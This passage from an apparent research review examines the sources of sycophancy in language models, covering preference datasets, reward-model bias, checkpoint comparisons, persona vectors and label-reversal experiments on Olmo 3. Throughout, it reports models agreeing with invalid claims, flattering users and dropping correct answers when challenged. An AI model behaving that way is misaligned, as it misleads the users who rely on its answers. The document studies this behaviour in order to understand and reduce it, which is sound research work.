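Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement more strongly on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. Training on Arena votes would reward a model for siding with, say, a user who insists that a friend deserved to be deceived, while training on Community Alignment would mildly discourage this. The effect of human preference data on sycophancy therefore depends on the dataset.

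Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that how each project collected its labels explains part of the difference. Arena voters are real users choosing the answer they like, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of a user. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that labels favour agreement most when the person with the mistaken view also judges the answers. However, the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers.

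The margin also depended on what the user asked for. When Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, it was −3.5%, so voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Resistance to sycophancy also varied within Community Alignment. Its American annotators preferred the more agreeable answer to invalid factual claims by a margin of +10.1%, though this comes from only 375 pairs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validating answers is weak and often occurs where agreement is appropriate. Their figures for inappropriate agreement seem to support this. In 8.8% of HH-RLHF pairs, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately, and in 6.4% only the rejected answer did, a difference of just 2.3 points. In the remaining pairs, the two answers did not differ in this respect.

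But most of those pairs are ties, which provide little evidence of how much labellers like inappropriate agreement. Shapira and colleagues' analysis implies that a reward gap comes only from pairs in which the answers differ in such agreement. In those pairs, labellers chose the inappropriately agreeing answer about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The answers also differed in other ways, so agreement may not fully explain the labellers' choices. Still, the signal in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena seems more rare than weak, and a reward model can learn from rare examples.

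Labellers may also teach models to avoid disagreement by penalising it when it is wrong. When only one of two Arena answers wrongly challenged the user, voters chose that answer about 26% of the time. This preference is sensible, but a reward model that can't tell whether the user is right might learn from it that contradicting users is bad in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly worry that data full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. If so, a reward model built on a better-informed base model might learn less sycophancy from the same labels.

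These results depend on how well a language model can grade agreement. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of 398 test examples, and two other graders gave a positive overall margin in all three datasets. On individual pairs, though, any two graders agreed on which answer was more validating only 54–61% of the time. Random grading errors would usually make a real preference look smaller, but they also make the figures for small groups unreliable.

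### Gentle wording and uncritical advice

Many conversations contain no claim that a grader can mark as right or wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied personal advice, where a model can flatter users by comforting them uncritically or accepting a doubtful description of their situation. The study compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice from three datasets.

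The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect, hedged language. Preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing or suggested ways of coping when the user needed to act. These labels rewarded a gentle manner without clearly rewarding uncritical advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that a later version of the study covers four datasets and again finds only small differences.

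Instructions to labellers might reduce even this. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) asked annotators to concentrate on the substance of answers and explain their choices. Only 1.4% of the explanations mentioned factors that the researchers classed as sycophantic, and 5.9% mentioned style. That is encouraging, but people swayed by a flattering answer may not realise it or may not write it down.

### Small biases in labels, large biases in reward models

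A slight preference in the labels can become a strong one in a reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the effects of rewriting for the effects of the feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on the same preference data.

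They also examined 2,500 pairs from that training data. When only one answer used a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices about lists differed from the human majority's only 12.6% of the time, because people liked lists too. Their choices about jargon differed more than half the time, although labellers had favoured it only slightly.

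Averaged over the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose a response in which a feature was exaggerated (correlation −0.12), while reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models use superficial features as a proxy for quality. For example, jargon may often accompany expertise in ordinary answers, so a reward model may still reward it when a rewrite adds jargon without expertise.

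Sycophancy followed a different pattern, with the reward models choosing sycophantic answers about as often as people did, although they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges did exaggerate the preference, choosing the sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Replacing human labellers with AI judges could therefore make preference data more sycophantic. The test used invented questions that expressed an opinion, and its example of a sycophantic answer praises the user's "insightful question", so the test may measure flattery more than acceptance of false claims.

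To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the preferred answer as the winner. Further training on these pairs cut average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% without noticeably lowering scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon.

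The same method slightly worsened the results for lists and for sycophancy, where disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers a little less often than people did, so the extra pairs moved them further from human judgement. Whether that is a failure depends on the goal, since a developer who wants less sycophancy than human raters would choose should expect to disagree with them.

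The four reward models came from two families, Gemma and Llama, and were trained on the same labels, so they could be used to compare base models. But the main results average over all four, so they don't show whether one family exaggerated the biases more than the other.

### Typical text and the loss of variety

When given the same prompt repeatedly, such as a request for a joke about coffee, tuned models often give nearly the same answer every time, while a base model would give many different ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference labels are partly responsible, because raters favour familiar, predictable text.

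They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. From it they took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores, then measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a base model gave to its words. More typical answers received higher helpfulness ratings. The researchers express the effect as a weight, α, in this equation:

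reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability)

They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, with an uncertainty of 0.07 each way. Putting this reward into the ideal solution from the previous section gives:

tuned probability ∝ reference probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Tuning multiplies the log-odds between two equally good answers by 1 + α/β. Suppose a base model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. With α = 0.57, tuning would change the split to about 65/35 at β = 1 and 94/6 at β = 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative, because the estimates of α come from average probabilities per token and from helpfulness ratings, and neither is on quite the scale the formula requires.

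A preference for typical text magnifies differences that the base model already has, whereas a fixed preference for agreement adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the base. A new base model might produce a different joke most often, and tuning would then make that joke dominant. Changing the base could therefore change which answer the model repeats without making it less repetitive.

The argument requires the new base model to give high probability to the same kinds of text that raters find typical. The similar estimates from Llama and GLM suggest that this is common, at least among large models. But Zhang and colleagues used the two models only to analyse the same ratings, and did not tune each one to see whether it lost variety. Their estimate of how much raters favour typical text may also partly reflect real differences in quality. Base models give low probability to clumsy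 or incoherent sentences, which raters can reasonably mark down even when the facts are correct.

Tuned models seem to keep much of the base model's variety. Asking a tuned model for several answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing. To restore diversity, changing the prompt may do more than changing the base model, and it takes almost no effort.

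### From the labels to the tuned model

Labels that favour a behaviour do not always make it more common. The reward model for Claude 2 was trained partly on HH-RLHF, where answers that agreed with the user were more likely to be preferred. Yet when Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common: adopting a user's wrong answer to a question, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The model also rewarded truthfulness, which may have outweighed agreement on these tasks. A version of the reward model prompted to favour truthful answers reduced sycophancy further, so the original probably still rewarded it to some extent.

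Training on preference data can also strengthen a behaviour that the labels don't appear to reward. The Olmo 3 pairs made a model more sycophantic, although a judge found almost no preference for agreement in them. Cheng and colleagues may have found something similar. Across the eight assistants they tested, 90% of answers accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% for human advisers, and 53% offered coping strategies instead of action, compared with 17%. The preference data they examined favoured neither behaviour. The assistants' developers may have used other preference data, or the behaviours may come from SFT or pretraining, in which case an audit of preference labels couldn't detect their source.

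An audit can also miss a cause that it doesn't test for. Sharma and colleagues' regression could detect only the 23 features on its list, and an audit that measures only agreement will not find a difference between the models that wrote the answers. An audit also doesn't show how a particular base model will generalise from the pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets they graded, so it remains open whether a model tuned on Arena votes would side with users on invalid moral claims more often than one tuned on Community Alignment, or whether the choice of base model would affect this more than the choice of dataset.

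## Measurements at each stage of training

To find out when a behaviour appears, researchers run the same test on a checkpoint from each stage of training: the base model, the SFT model, the preference-tuned model and the final release. If the SFT model is already as sycophantic as the release, the model's own preference tuning can't have added much sycophancy. This works only if developers publish intermediate checkpoints, so most results come from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

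Base models are the hardest to test, because researchers have to rewrite a conversation as a document with labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:", and the continuation may ramble or ignore the question. Yang and colleagues gave models forum posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and asked for a verdict. SmolLM3's base model sided with the poster on 0.2% of posts and Olmo 3's on 99.7%. Each model gave almost the same verdict whatever the post, so this gap isn't a difference in sycophancy.

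### The dispute over base models

In 2022, Perez and colleagues showed models a short biography of a user with a stated opinion, then asked the models which of two positions they supported. Large pretrained models already tended to side with the user, and RLHF neither strengthened nor removed the tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters. It grew with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further.

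The same year, the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the later disagreement about where sycophancy comes from to differences in what researchers measured. But nostalgebraist used the same kind of question as Perez and colleagues. If both results are right, some base models agree with users much more readily than others.

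### Three tests on three open models

Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model. They used three existing tests:

- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions. When the model answers correctly, it then meets a claim that some wrong answer is right, backed by nothing, by claimed expertise, by an explanation or by an invented citation. The score is the share of these challenges that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.
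- Perez and colleagues' test measures how often the model sides with the user's opinion. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT, the test from Cheng and colleagues' study of personal advice, measures how often answers comfort the user, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's framing.

The table gives the percentage of responses that counted as sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned | Final |
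|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
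| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT model's score is at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and three of those four rows are for Olmo 3. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

The advice results support them best. All three model families gained at least 27 points between the base model and SFT, and at most 4 points from preference tuning. The base scores are not very reliable, since they include only coherent answers, which the base models produced less than half the time. But the gains are far too large for this alone to explain.

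The 92% figure is less impressive for opinions, because a model with no tendency to agree would still score 50%. If only the excess over 50% is counted, Tülu 3's SFT model has 83% of the preference-tuned model's sycophancy, and Olmo 3's SFT model has 68% of the final model's. Percentage points also understate changes near the top of the scale. Tülu 3 gained 12.7 points at SFT and 7.2 at preference tuning, but the gains are roughly equal in log-odds (0.77 and 0.72), which is the scale on which the reward gap and β act.

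The ELEPHANT average also leaves out some of the largest changes. On forum posts where the poster was in the wrong, preference tuning raised the share of answers that avoided direct guidance from 65.8% to 83.9% for Olmo 3 and from 67.2% to 82.8% for Tülu 3. It also lowered the share of answers in which Olmo 3 accepted the poster's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in preference labels, which rewarded indirect language but not acceptance of the user's framing.

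Some of the change in sycophancy happens outside SFT and preference tuning. Olmo 3's largest rise in sycophancy on opinion questions, 11.7 points, came in the final round of reinforcement learning, after preference tuning. SmolLM3's midtraining checkpoint, from before SFT, sided with users on 96.1% of opinion questions, the highest rate of any SmolLM3 checkpoint, but gave up correct answers in only 24.5% of SycEval challenges, the lowest rate. This checkpoint writes out its reasoning, so it isn't fully comparable with the others. Still, because it ranked so differently on the two tests, there may be no single stage at which sycophancy appears.

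The three families are not independent either, since SmolLM3's preference data includes the Tülu 3 preference mixture, and both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 reuse Tülu 3 data for SFT. This overlap allows a rough comparison of how similar preference data affects different models. Preference tuning lowered the SycEval score by 5.4 points in SmolLM3 and 5.8 in Tülu 3, but it left SmolLM3's score on opinions unchanged and raised Tülu 3's by 7.2 points. SmolLM3's opinion score was already 91.8%, so it had less room to rise. SmolLM3 also used a different tuning algorithm and some extra preference pairs, so the starting model is only one possible explanation for the difference.

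### Scoring the training data

To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues used the sycophancy direction in each model's activations. They had calculated this direction from 450 of the opinion questions, as the average difference in activations between the answer that agreed with the user and the other answer.

They checked that the direction affects behaviour by adding it to the activations while models answered 20 new prompts, including one from a teacher who had told a class that blood is blue inside the body. On a 100-point scale, sycophancy rose by about 27 points in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but by only 7 in Olmo 3.

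Next, Yang and colleagues ran samples from each training dataset through the models and measured how far the activations lay along the sycophancy direction. SFT answers scored higher than preference answers in Tülu 3, lower in Olmo 3, and about the same in SmolLM3. But the models train on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from SFT. They infer that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

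The top-ranked datasets make this hard to accept. Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of school maths problems, followed by datasets of Python exercises and more maths. In a typical problem, a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his cattle to check a news report, and nobody seeks the model's agreement. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring text often contains named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". The questions used to derive the direction also open with a friendly self-introduction, so the scores may partly measure tone and subject matter. For Tülu 3, the ranking of datasets also changed almost completely when the researchers used the base model's direction instead of the final model's.

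The number of examples in a dataset is also a poor guide to its influence, because preference tuning teaches a model the difference between two answers. A small preference dataset in which the preferred answer is consistently a little more sycophantic could have more effect than a large SFT dataset in which sycophancy is common but incidental.

### How far a claim moves an answer

In the SycEval results, base models give up correct answers more often than SFT models do. This could mean that SFT makes models less deferential, or just that it makes them surer of their answers. Yao and colleagues separate the two explanations using multiple-choice questions. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and read the probability the model gives to each letter. They then calculate three quantities:

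- Firmness is the logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer divided by the probability of the suggested answer, measured without the suggestion.
- Push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that logarithm.
- A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the firmness.

Suppose a base model gives Canberra a probability of 60% and Sydney 20%. Its firmness is log(60/20), or 1.1. After the user suggests Sydney, the probabilities become 35% for Canberra and 45% for Sydney. The logarithm falls to −0.25, so the push is 1.35 and the answer flips to Sydney.

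Suppose a tuned model starts with 96% for Canberra and 1% for Sydney, which is a firmness of 4.6. The same push of 1.35 changes the probabilities to about 92% and 3.7%, and the model still answers Canberra. Counting changed answers would make the tuned model look much less sycophantic, even though the user's claim affected both models equally.

Yao and colleagues measured 13 checkpoints from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer over its nearest rival by 2 to 20, while accuracy changed much less on most of the question sets. The effect of the statement "I think the answer is B" on that lead varied much less. Tuned models therefore switched answers less often than their base models, even though the statement's effect was no weaker. This may partly explain why De Marez and colleagues found that tuning usually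 made large models more robust.

Every base model already gave more weight to some claims than to others. A professor's statement moved the answer more than a statement from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and "I insist" moved it more than "I think the answer might be". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons in each of five model families on four question sets. The released model ranked the two claims in the same order as its base model in 196 of the 200 cases.

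This is good evidence that deference to claims in a prompt begins in pretraining, but it concerns the order of the claims, not the size of their effects. Part of the effect isn't deference, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about the right answer but had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, the professor's and user's statements each had an effect about one unit of log-odds larger than this bare mention. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the difference was two to four units.

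In Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, post-training added about as much deference as the base model already had. Yao and colleagues attribute differences in the size of this increase to the post-training recipe. But Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 have different recipes and the same base model, so the base model could also be the reason. OLMo 2's deference grew several-fold, even though its post-training was adapted from Tülu 3's. The strong claim fits these results in one respect, since every base model showed the behaviour, but the size of the increase may well depend on the base model.

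### Objections after the model has answered

Base models behaved differently when the objection came after the answer. Yao and colleagues let each model answer, then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This reply gives no reason to change the answer and suggests no alternative. They divided the questions into five equal groups by how sure the model was of its answer, to compare base and tuned models that were equally sure.

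The base models of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral mostly kept their answers. They abandoned almost none of their firmest answers and at most 20% at every other level of firmness, except for Qwen2.5's two least firm levels. Released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Every tuned checkpoint abandoned answers more often than its base model at every level of firmness.

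The change was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT model gave in most and preference tuning reduced the behaviour, while in OLMo 2 it increased at each stage. On SycEval, preference tuning also lowered the score in Tülu 3, but raised it in Olmo 3. Preference tuning can evidently increase or reduce this behaviour, depending on the data and the starting model.

Tuned models changed their answers far more often when the user named a different answer than when the user only objected. They adopted the user's suggestion on 61–100% of questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers. Llama 3.1's base model also switched about half the time, however firm its original answer was, so base models resist a bare objection much better than a specific alternative.

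Base models that keep their answers may not be treating the user's message as a challenge. A model that predicts text may repeat the letter it has just written because repetition is common in documents. OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter, so the researchers had to leave it out. Yao and colleagues also cite Genadi and colleagues, who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. However, when Yao and colleagues ran base models in the chat format of their tuned versions, the format neither created nor removed the behaviours they measured.

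The wording of the objection helps explain some conflicting results. SycEval's challenges always name a wrong answer, and half of them come before the question, in a fresh conversation, which makes that half closer to a claim in the prompt than to an objection. High scores from base models are therefore unsurprising. The difference between the objections may also explain why Blank and colleagues, whose objection named no alternative, found a much larger jump at Olmo 3's DPO stage than the 3.3 points on SycEval.

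### The same base models with opposite results

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute much more to post-training. They tested five model families on seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer, irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier turn in which the assistant has already chosen wrongly. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue and gave the cue's answer with it.

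| Family | Flips, base model | Flips, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Four of the five base models almost never followed the cues. Gupta and colleagues also tested the intermediate stages of OLMo 2. The share of correct answers that flipped rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. An internal direction that separates flips from non-flips was nearly as accurate after SFT as in the final model, so preference tuning seems to have changed little.

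The counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a model can flip only on questions it answers correctly without the cue, and a base model may answer fewer correctly in an unfamiliar format. OLMo 2's base model has about 4% as many flips as the final model, but its flip rate is about 9% of the SFT model's, which is still a very large difference.

Yao and colleagues argue that flip counts explain the disagreement, because a claim can influence a base model without changing its answer. This explains part of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues looked for traces of the cues inside the base models. They took the prompts on which a tuned model had flipped or resisted, ran them through its base model, and checked whether the activations distinguished the two groups. Because some questions are harder than others, they subtracted the result for the same questions without the cue. A user's suggested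 answer left a clear trace, while the other cues left little or none. Both studies therefore find that base models register a direct claim about the answer.

But flip counts can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies' results on flips also conflict. When a claim came before the question, Yao and colleagues found that tuned models flipped less often than their base models, while Gupta and colleagues found that they flipped far more often. Both studies tested Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and they used some of the same questions.

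Pooling seven cues could explain some of the gap, since base models may ignore a fake assistant turn but respond to a suggestion. The prompts and scoring also differed. Gupta and colleagues gave base models the same prompts as tuned models and read the probabilities of 16 letters. Yao and colleagues read only the letters offered as answers and, in their main comparison, used a plain format for base models. Until someone runs both sets of prompts in one set-up, the flip rates of base models are weak evidence for either side. The finding that SFT makes models more likely to give way in conversation is more secure, because it doesn't depend on counting flips from a claim in the prompt.

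### Directions that form early in pretraining

A base model might be able to imitate sycophancy without being sycophantic by default. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) investigated when this ability forms. They had checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model write about a character with a trait, such as sycophancy or cruelty, and about a character with the opposite trait. A judge model kept only coherent passages that displayed the intended trait. They call the difference between the two sets' average activations a persona vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations should make its answers display more of the trait.

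Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model writes coherent text. Vectors from early checkpoints still increased the corresponding traits in the fully tuned model, though they pointed in a noticeably different direction from those at the end of pretraining. Results were broadly similar for Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model trained on a different corpus, although its earliest available checkpoint was 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

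Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms these traits and that post-training only adjusts how strongly models express them. They suggest intervening early in pretraining, for example by filtering the data, but they did not test this. Their evidence is about what a model can represent. Any model that predicts novels and forum arguments well needs some representation of flatterers and murderers, but it need not behave like either when it answers a question.

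These vectors appear early in training, and two quite different corpora both produced a usable direction for sycophancy, so a model trained on any broad sample of human writing will probably be able to flatter. Changing the corpus is therefore unlikely to remove that ability, but filtering could still change how often the model flatters. The theory of preference tuning implies that the starting rate and the quality of the model's corrections both matter, and a persona vector measures neither.

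Moskvoretskii and colleagues also report that adding the sycophancy vector had less effect after DPO than after SFT, which they interpret as suppression by preference data. Yet Olmo 3 became more sycophantic during DPO in all three of Yang and colleagues' tests. Both results can be true because the steering effect is the difference between a model's behaviour with and without the vector. If a model is already more sycophantic without the vector, there is less room for the vector to increase sycophancy. A weaker steering effect is therefore not good evidence that preference tuning reduced sycophancy.

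### Text written by preference-tuned models

All these studies infer where a behaviour came from by the training stage at which it appears in one model. They therefore can't rule out that it came from preference labels used to train an older model, whose answers then became part of the newer model's training text.

Text written by tuned models can enter training at several points. Web pages collected since late 2022 contain answers copied from ChatGPT and its competitors. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes reasoning written by Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ, as well as Tülu 3's SFT data converted to plain text. Several of SmolLM3's SFT datasets consist of answers by Qwen3-32B. Tuned models can also shape a corpus by choosing which documents to keep.

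The jump in sycophancy at SFT has at least two possible explanations. The example answers may pass on sycophancy from the models that wrote them, or any training in the role of a helpful assistant may make a model compliant, whoever wrote the examples. If the first is right, replacing the SFT answers would reduce sycophancy, and replacing the base model might do little. If the second is right, even human-written answers could produce sycophancy. Comparing checkpoints can't distinguish the two.

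Yang and colleagues made a preliminary check with 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies, where users had preferred one reply in each pair. The preferred reply lay further along the sycophancy direction in only about 52% of pairs, and both replies scored well below the SFT and preference data. This is weak evidence that ordinary human votes favour the direction only slightly. The check doesn't measure what a tuned model passes on through its answers, and the low scores may have other causes, because people write differently from assistants for many reasons unrelated to sycophancy.

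Their scores for individual SFT datasets also hint at inherited sycophancy. In Tülu 3, three datasets with human-written answers (OpenAssistant, No Robots and Aya) scored below the average for all training data. In SmolLM3, a version of Aya with answers by Qwen3-32B scored above that model's average. But the cheerful style of modern assistants would also produce this pattern, and scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

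Qwen2.5 is the most suggestive case, since its base model was the only one of the five in Gupta and colleagues' study that followed misleading cues as readily as a tuned model. Its developers had used tuned Qwen2 models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, which Gupta and colleagues mention as a possible cause but could not test. Instruction-like text might have the same effect even if no preference-tuned model wrote it, and one unusual model is not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

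The base models that Perez and colleagues and Wei and colleagues studied date from 2022, before chatbot answers had spread across the web, so the models' agreement with users' opinions is unlikely to come from the output of preference-tuned assistants. Human writing alone seems to be enough to produce this agreement, though it may not always do so, since nostalgebraist found little of it in OpenAI's models.

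There is less reason to think that human writing alone teaches models to abandon a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason. Chatbot text in the corpus doesn't seem to be enough either, because the base models in Yao and colleagues' study came out well after ChatGPT and still mostly kept their answers. If preference-shaped text causes this form of sycophancy, it more likely enters through SFT examples than through pretraining web pages. In that case, a laboratory that replaced its pretraining corpus but kept its SFT answers would probably see the behaviour return at SFT, before it trained on its own preference data.

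## Experiments that change the preference data and keep the base model

Researchers can test whether different labels would have prevented a behaviour by starting several training runs from the same checkpoint and giving each one different preference data. All the runs share a base model and SFT, so any difference in behaviour too large to be chance must come from the preference data. Comparing checkpoints can't test this, because it only shows when a behaviour appears.

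Reversing the preference labels gives the cleanest comparison because both runs use the same prompts and answers. Writing new answers to the same prompts is less clean because they may also differ in length, tone or quality. In reinforcement learning, an experimenter can change the judge's instructions, but the model then also writes different answers as it learns.

Any of these experiments can show that a behaviour depends on the preference data, but researchers would have to repeat the experiment on another base model to find out what that model would do.

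### Reversing the labels on Olmo 3

Blank and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind. Their test uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. All 49 models in the study got the same 1,032 of its 14,042 questions right, and the researchers used 1,000 of these, so the questions are easy. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." None of the objections named another answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

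The label-reversal experiment used the half of Olmo 3's preference data in which Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the answers. The sycophancy rate rose from 12% to 35% with the original labels, which prefer the larger model's answers, and fell to 0.6% with the labels reversed. (The paper's detailed results give 38.1% instead of 35%, and the figures below follow those results.) Both runs used the same text, so the labels caused the difference.

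Under the ideal formula for preference tuning, reversing every label would reverse the shift in log-odds without changing its size. The actual shifts were about +1.5 and −3.2. The reversed run also damaged the model, whose accuracy on the full exam fell from 56% to 39%. About a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice, mostly because they ran past the length limit.

Qwen3-0.6B also may not resist pressure in any useful sense. It changed only 0.6% of its answers when the user objected without suggesting an alternative, but 59.1% when the user named a wrong answer. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 13.6% and 54.0%. The small model may repeat its previous answer when it has no other to copy. If so, the student (the model trained on the teachers' answers) may have learned partly to respond to what the user says, which is desirable unless the user is wrong. Several of the objections are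 also instructions, so a model that changes its answer after "Correct yourself" may be following the instruction more than deferring to the user's opinion.

### What the student learns from two teachers

Suppose someone has to guess which of two answers Qwen3-32B wrote. The best evidence is how much more probable each answer is under Qwen3-32B than under Qwen3-0.6B. Preference tuning on these pairs gives the student the same problem, so the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of that ratio. Blank and colleagues approximate it for sycophancy as:

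log-ratio = ln(preferred teacher's sycophancy rate ÷ rejected teacher's sycophancy rate)

For the original pair, the log-ratio is ln(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1. The researchers then trained 15 more students on answers from other pairs of teachers, with both teachers in each pair from the same family (Qwen3, OLMo 2 or Llama 3). The log-ratio explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy (R² = 0.76).

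The argument from probabilities applies to answers like those in the training data, which contain almost no objections from users. To extend it to situations the data don't cover, we must assume that the student will still copy the difference between its teachers. The correlation supports that assumption, but the individual results fit it less consistently. The table shows eight of the runs, with each teacher's own sycophancy rate in brackets. The SFT model started at 12.5%.

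| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
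| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet training the student to prefer the larger model's answers doubled the student's rate of sycophancy, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers halved it. In these two runs, the student became more sycophantic when the preferred teacher was the larger one, not the more sycophantic one. The OLMo 2 pair showed the opposite pattern. Its smaller model is more sycophantic, and preferring that model's answers made the student more sycophantic, while preferring the larger model's answers left the student's rate about the same. Size and sycophancy usually go together in the other pairs, so we can't tell from the R² how much each contributes. Choosing two equally sycophantic teachers, as Blank and colleagues recommend, might not be enough if one is much more capable than the other.

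The student can also become more sycophantic than either teacher. Qwen3-32B gave way 13.6% of the time, and the student trained to prefer its answers gave way 38.1% of the time. Imitation alone would not be expected to cause this. But preference tuning rewards the student for moving away from the rejected teacher as well as towards the preferred one, and the pairs contain no signal to stop at the preferred teacher's level.

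To see how much the contrast matters, the researchers trained the SFT model to imitate only the preferred answers from the full Olmo 3 preference dataset. Its sycophancy rate rose to 21.3%, less than half of the increase from DPO. They also tried six other preference-tuning methods, all of which produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO's 31.6%:

| Method | Sycophancy rate | Unreadable second answers |
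|---|---|---|
| Imitating preferred answers | 21.3% | 0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 11% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 14% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27% |
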